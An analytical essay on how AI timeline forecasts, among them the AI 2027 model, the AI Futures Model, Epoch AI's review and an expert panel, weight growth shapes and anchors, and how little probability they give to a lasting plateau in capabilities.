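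If forecasters build a new model after a surprise, they can't count the surprise as evidence for it. A model designed to produce a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 will give that observation a high probability whether or not the model is right. Its first test is the next measurement, so its starting weight has to come from how plausible its assumptions are.

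## What weights have AI forecasters used, and how did they defend them?

Forecasters who publish their weights have mostly assigned them to different rates of AI capability growth or to different measures to extrapolate, and almost never to a ceiling. The model behind *AI 2027* gave 10% to growth that keeps slowing but never stops. Later models from the same group include a ceiling, but only above superintelligence. Any probability of a lasting plateau is therefore in the tails of these forecasts, combined with the probability of slow progress and of errors in the model.

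### The growth shapes behind *AI 2027*

In *Timelines Forecast* (April 2025), Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of their two methods extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon from 15 minutes, with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years, while Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough. Each divided their probability among three growth shapes.

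| Shape | Lifland | Jurkovic | Each doubling takes | Ten-year tasks | 1.5-month tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 45% | 40% | 10% less time than the last | April 2028 | August 2027 |
| Exponential | 45% | 50% | the same time | April 2031 | December 2028 |
| Subexponential | 10% | 10% | 10% more time than the last | March 2039 | February 2031 |

The dates follow from the median inputs alone. They leave out AI's help with AI research, the time needed to make the system cheap and fast, and the lead of labs' unreleased models over public ones.

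Subexponential growth has no ceiling. With these inputs, n doublings take 45 × (1.1ⁿ − 1) months, so after t months the horizon has grown by a factor of (1 + t/45)^7.3. Neither forecaster gave any weight to a horizon that levels off.

They had two reasons for the large superexponential share. METR's time horizons had been doubling about twice as fast since 2024, though they noted this rested on few data points. They also thought going from one-month to two-month tasks is a smaller step for people than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They gave no specific reason for the 10% on subexponential growth.

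The shape of growth mattered less in the full model than in the table, because AI's help with research speeds up progress in every branch, including the one called exponential. With Lifland's other inputs at their medians, the model gave January 2027 for superexponential growth and September 2028 for exponential.

The only ceiling in the forecast was on a benchmark score, not on the capability itself. Lifland and Jurkovic's other method started from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with numerical scores. They fitted a logistic curve to the record scores and drew its upper limit from a bell curve centred on 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Moving the limit by 0.25 shifted the predicted date of saturation, which they defined as a score of 1.5, by about half a year.

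### The dispute over the accelerating curve

In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a critique of the model. One objection was that "superexponential" covers infinitely many curves, and that the forecasters had picked an extreme one without justifying it. With the forecasters' median inputs, their curve becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. A Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave a median arrival date of 2035 for a superhuman coder.

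titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three parameters. They matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The forecasters had fixed the 10% speed-up per doubling without allowing for any uncertainty in it, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

Another objection was that the model, when run backwards, implied that AI's help had made AI progress about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic estimated that speedup at 3% to 30%.

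Lifland and his colleagues accepted that they had explained the superexponential share poorly, but they didn't lower it, and they now think it should have been higher than 45%. They argued that horizons must eventually become infinite, and also pointed to general skills such as planning, dividing up a project and noticing mistakes. Going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks would mostly require more of these skills, while going from one minute to two depends more on specialised knowledge. General skills carry over from one task to another, so improving them should lengthen the horizon faster.

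They also answered the nanosecond test by arguing that the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. That reply is fair if growth is superexponential, but it doesn't help show that it is. The group agreed that the recent speed-up in METR's data was not strong evidence of superexponential growth, so the 45% rested mainly on an argument about skills.

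The argument is at least testable. Lifland's intuition is that substantial acceleration will begin at horizons of weeks to months. If the 50% horizon is about 40 hours, the 80% horizon is probably around 8 hours, so the steady trend so far is only weak evidence against his view. At the current pace, the 80% horizon will reach two working weeks in about a year. If he is right, doubling times should be visibly shortening by then.

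### From August 2027 to November 2029

Corrections moved Lifland's median for the time-horizon method 27 months later, but changes to the growth shapes account for only a small part of that. In May 2025 he made several changes in response to another critic, Peter Johnson, which together moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change allowed for diminishing returns to software research and added 13 months. Another change added five months. Lifland stopped choosing the growth shape once at the start of each simulation. Growth is now superexponential from the outset in 25% of simulations, and in the rest the chance of switching to it rises as horizons lengthen.

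titotal then found a bug in how the model filled in AI's speed-up of research between the present and the arrival of a superhuman coder. Lifland's inputs were a multiplier of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end. He had meant to interpolate the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87 at the halfway point. The code interpolated the whole multiplier, giving √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. Fixing this added another nine months and brought the median to November 2029.

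The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid titotal and Johnson $500 each but maintained that 2027 was still a serious possibility. Lifland had allowed for unknown errors in his overall forecast from the beginning. His median was 2030, later than either method gave in April, and he has since said he is glad he made that adjustment.

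### One number in place of three shapes

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced the three shapes with a single number, d. Each doubling of the horizon takes d times as much progress in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, as the one before. Growth is superexponential if d is below 1, exponential if it equals 1 and subexponential if it is above 1. Lifland's median for d was 0.92. He considered values as low as 0.7 too aggressive, partly because they fit past data badly.

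Fifteen doublings would take an 80% horizon from 8 hours to about 130 working years. The table shows how much progress they require.

| d | Fifteenth doubling, compared with the first | All fifteen doublings | Infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 23% | 7.9 units | 10 units |
| 0.92 | 31% | 8.9 units | 12.5 units |
| 1 | 100% | 15 units | never |
| 1.1 | 380% | 31.8 units | never |

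With d at 0.92, going from a horizon of 130 working years to an infinite one takes only 3.6 units. A forecaster who is unsure how long a horizon AI needs can therefore get a fairly narrow range of dates just by assuming acceleration. If d is 1, the same uncertainty spreads the dates over many more years.

The model's main milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. Setting d to 1 delays it by an amount that depends heavily on the other inputs:

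| Inputs | Automated coder if d = 1 |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's, otherwise unchanged | 2034, five years later than before |
| Kokotajlo's, but with the horizon doubling about every 4 months | 2030 |
| One reader's test of the public model | 2042 |
| Kwa's test | 2049, compared with 2028 for the most aggressive setting |

In his research note for METR, Kwa called this an extreme sensitivity that he wouldn't endorse. The 2030 date shows why forecasters have to set the growth shape and the current pace together. If they assume the faster trend since 2024 will continue, dropping the superexponential assumption delays the forecast by only about a year.

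Kokotajlo preferred a superexponential on theoretical grounds, but he didn't read the recent speed-up as evidence for it. Other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones nobody expected to grow superexponentially, and labs had been expanding reinforcement learning at a rate they couldn't maintain. He thought a slowdown within the next year or two was more likely than not. A year later, METR's trend shows no slowdown, though the two years in his forecast aren't over.

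The continuous parameter improves on three categories because it lets growth be slightly faster or slower than exponential. But it can't make the horizon level off, however large d is. The full model has a ceiling, at what the group calls the limits of intelligence, but simulations reach it only after AI has far surpassed human researchers. Investment, chip production and hiring can slow down in the simulations, which delays the milestones.

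The group then adjusts the model's results by judgment. Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, citing unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data, and put his 90th percentile at 2085. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range, leaving a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. The group wrote that it "wouldn't dream of confidently extrapolating this trend for thirty years", citing Lindy's Law, even though some of its simulations run past 2050.

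### Three ways to anchor the forecast

By April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues had moved his median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In its next update, in August, the AI Futures Project changed what its forecasters weighted. Instead of relying on time horizons alone, each forecaster weighted three ways of estimating how capable an automated coder must be. These were based on AI's speed-up of coding (called coding uplift), the leading AI company's revenue, and the time horizon.

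Coding uplift got the most weight. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's site, the model gave it 49.9% in Kokotajlo's forecast, which leaves 50.1% for revenue and time horizons together. The group favoured uplift mainly because the uplift needed for an automated coder is easier to estimate than the time horizon it needs or the revenue it would bring in. It also expected uplift to follow an exponential more closely than time horizons do. It acknowledged that time horizons are easier to measure.

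A simplified version of the uplift method shows how much this choice helps. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coders twice as fast, that the speed-up's excess over 1 was doubling every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The table starts from mid-August 2026 and varies his inputs.

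| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Uplift needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | late May 2028 |
| 2 | 32 | early September 2028 |
| 4 | 20 | late September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 20 | end of April 2030 |

Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months, while raising the required time horizon from one month to 125 working years would add more than ten doublings, or over three years at the recent pace. The group's main reason for preferring uplift is therefore strong.

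But much of the uncertainty is now in the starting point, the estimate of current uplift. The figure of 4 is the average from an April survey of Anthropic staff, and 1.04 is Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, taken from a METR study whose participants probably gained less from AI than most coders do. The two figures imply dates 31 months apart. In an earlier exchange with Kwa, a member of the group doubted that uplift would give much narrower forecasts than time horizons, because so little was known about current uplift or its trend.

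The full model also uses an S-shaped logistic curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, AI would approach full automation without ever reaching it, which the group considers unrealistic. It therefore set the ceiling above 100%, so that the curve crosses 100% on a finite date. This is a reasonable way to model full automation, but it assumes that no important coding work will permanently need people.

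All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, so the weights had little effect on the result. Kokotajlo took this agreement as a reason to be slightly more confident. The forecasters had tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, though Lifland had seen the simplified uplift model's results, and the group acknowledged that it might have unconsciously favoured familiar answers. The methods also use the same projections of compute and staff. Each extrapolates a quantity that has no ceiling near the milestone, so their agreement is some evidence about the pace of progress but almost none about whether progress will plateau.

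Readers objected most to the revenue method. One pointed out that pilot projects and generous financing can keep revenue rising while capability stays flat. Another noted that competition can hold revenue down while capability rises. The group already expected revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold, but that adjustment was also a judgment.

The August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The group had previously been unclear about whether its dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, and some members had assumed there would be none. The November 2026 update built on this model and kept only the simulated paths that matched METR's report on Anthropic.

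### Epoch AI's weights on older models

Some years earlier, Epoch AI reviewed published forecasts of transformative or general AI, mostly from 2022 or before, and asked its staff to weight whole forecasting models. Each person estimated how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be "essentially accurate". Epoch rescaled the answers to add up to 100% and averaged them.

| Model | What it is based on | Weight | Chance by 2050 | Median |
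|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Cotra's estimates of the compute needed, from the brain and evolution | 50% | 47% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | Davidson's count of failed trials | 28% | 11% | after 2100 |
| Phase transitions | economic doublings between past changes such as industrialisation | 16% | 8% | after 2100 |
| Insights | the number of discoveries still needed | 3% | 8% | after 3000 |
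| Whole brain emulation | the technology needed to simulate a brain | 3% | 25% | 2064 |

The combined forecast gave a 27% chance by 2050 and 54% by 2100, with a median of 2089. One staff member put 83% on biological anchors and 8% on semi-informative priors, which gives about a 41% chance by 2050 when applied to the table, while another put 42% on biological anchors and 50% on semi-informative priors, which gives about 26%.

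Epoch AI also combined judgment-based forecasts. It gave the largest weight, 40%, to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records. The combined forecast had a median of 2045, more than forty years earlier than the median from the combined models. Epoch AI warned that the models' combined dates depended on the weights, and even more on the method of averaging.

Rescaling the answers also discarded the probability that none of the models is accurate. If someone gives the five models chances of 10%, 5%, 3%, 1% and 1% of being essentially accurate, the rescaled weights are 50%, 25%, 15%, 5% and 5%, which leave out the 80% chance that none of them is. This does no harm to a ranking of how far staff trusted each model, which is what Epoch AI wanted. But as a forecast, the rescaled weights greatly overstate the chance that one of the listed models is accurate.

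Newer data have since changed forecasts more than any reweighting has. A later model by Davidson, built on the same idea as biological anchors, predicted AGI around 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, updating its inputs for faster compute growth and algorithmic progress moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### What an expert panel's percentages mean

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reported that most forecasts fell far short of what leaders of AI companies were predicting. About half of the variation came from disagreement between experts, and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd counts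 a mathematical problem of that rank as solved in September 2026.

The panel also considered three scenarios for 2030. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. *Introducing LEAP* reported these figures as the chances of each scenario happening. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out the error, and the institute later corrected its report.

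A predicted share of votes equals a probability only if the panel will be unanimous. Suppose instead that 80% of panellists will recognise the scenario that best fits, and that the rest will split evenly between the other two. If p is the chance of rapid progress, its expected share is

0.8p + 0.1(1 − p),

which equals 23% when p is 19%. If only 60% of panellists will agree on the best match, the same answers imply quite different probabilities.

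| Scenario for 2030 | Predicted votes | Probability if 80% agree | Probability if 60% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | 23% | 19% | 8% |
| Moderate | 49% | 56% | 73% |
| Slow | 28% | 26% | 20% |

Even a correct probability of slow progress couldn't be used as a weight on saturation, because progress can be slow without saturating. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a useful assistant that hasn't transformed society. Exponential growth from a lower starting point could produce that, and so could a long delay in putting capable systems to use. The critique also argues that the slow scenario itself assumes quite a lot of progress, so people who expect much less have no suitable option.

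The panel's 2026 survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked about METR's time horizon in the near term and about AGI. The median expert expected AI to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047. Both answers assume that this happens this century, so they leave out any plateau that would prevent it. The near-term forecasts of METR's horizon don't show how much weight forecasters gave a plateau either, because they mostly reflect the expected pace of progress.

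### How much weight does a lasting plateau get?

None of these forecasts includes a probability that AI will permanently plateau below the milestone. The closest substitute is the probability that the milestone hasn't arrived by some late date, which is at least as high as the probability of a plateau that lasts until then.

| Forecast | Explicit weight on slower growth | Chance of no arrival by a late date |
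|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* model, April 2025 | 10% on doublings that keep getting longer | Lifland: over 10% for a superhuman coder by 2050 |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | values of d above 1 | Lifland: 10% for an automated coder by 2085 |
| August 2026 update | none among the three anchors | Halstead: 20% for an automated coder by January 2035 |
| Epoch AI's review | none | 46% by 2100 from models, 12% from judgment |
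| Expert panel | about 28% of votes for slow progress by 2030 | left out of the AGI dates |

Most of this probability comes from judgment or from wide distributions, with little argument for its size. For example, Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought that was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. Adding an 11% to 14% chance that the milestone never arrives would lower the model's figures by about as much. But he attributed the cuts to several omissions from the model and to unknown factors that could delay the milestone, so they aren't his estimate of the chance of a permanent plateau.

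The argument for an infinite horizon assumes that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so it would not persuade someone who expects a plateau below human experts. The argument about planning and correcting mistakes is better, because it leads to a prediction about horizons that METR may soon be able to measure. The case for using coding uplift should persuade even a sceptic that uplift is less sensitive to the choice of threshold, but it gives no reason to think that uplift will keep growing.

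Anyone who uses the August 2026 forecasts also has to add their own estimate of the chance of deliberate restraint. A 10% chance of restrictions that would prevent an automated coder until at least 2035 lowers Halstead's 80% to 72%.
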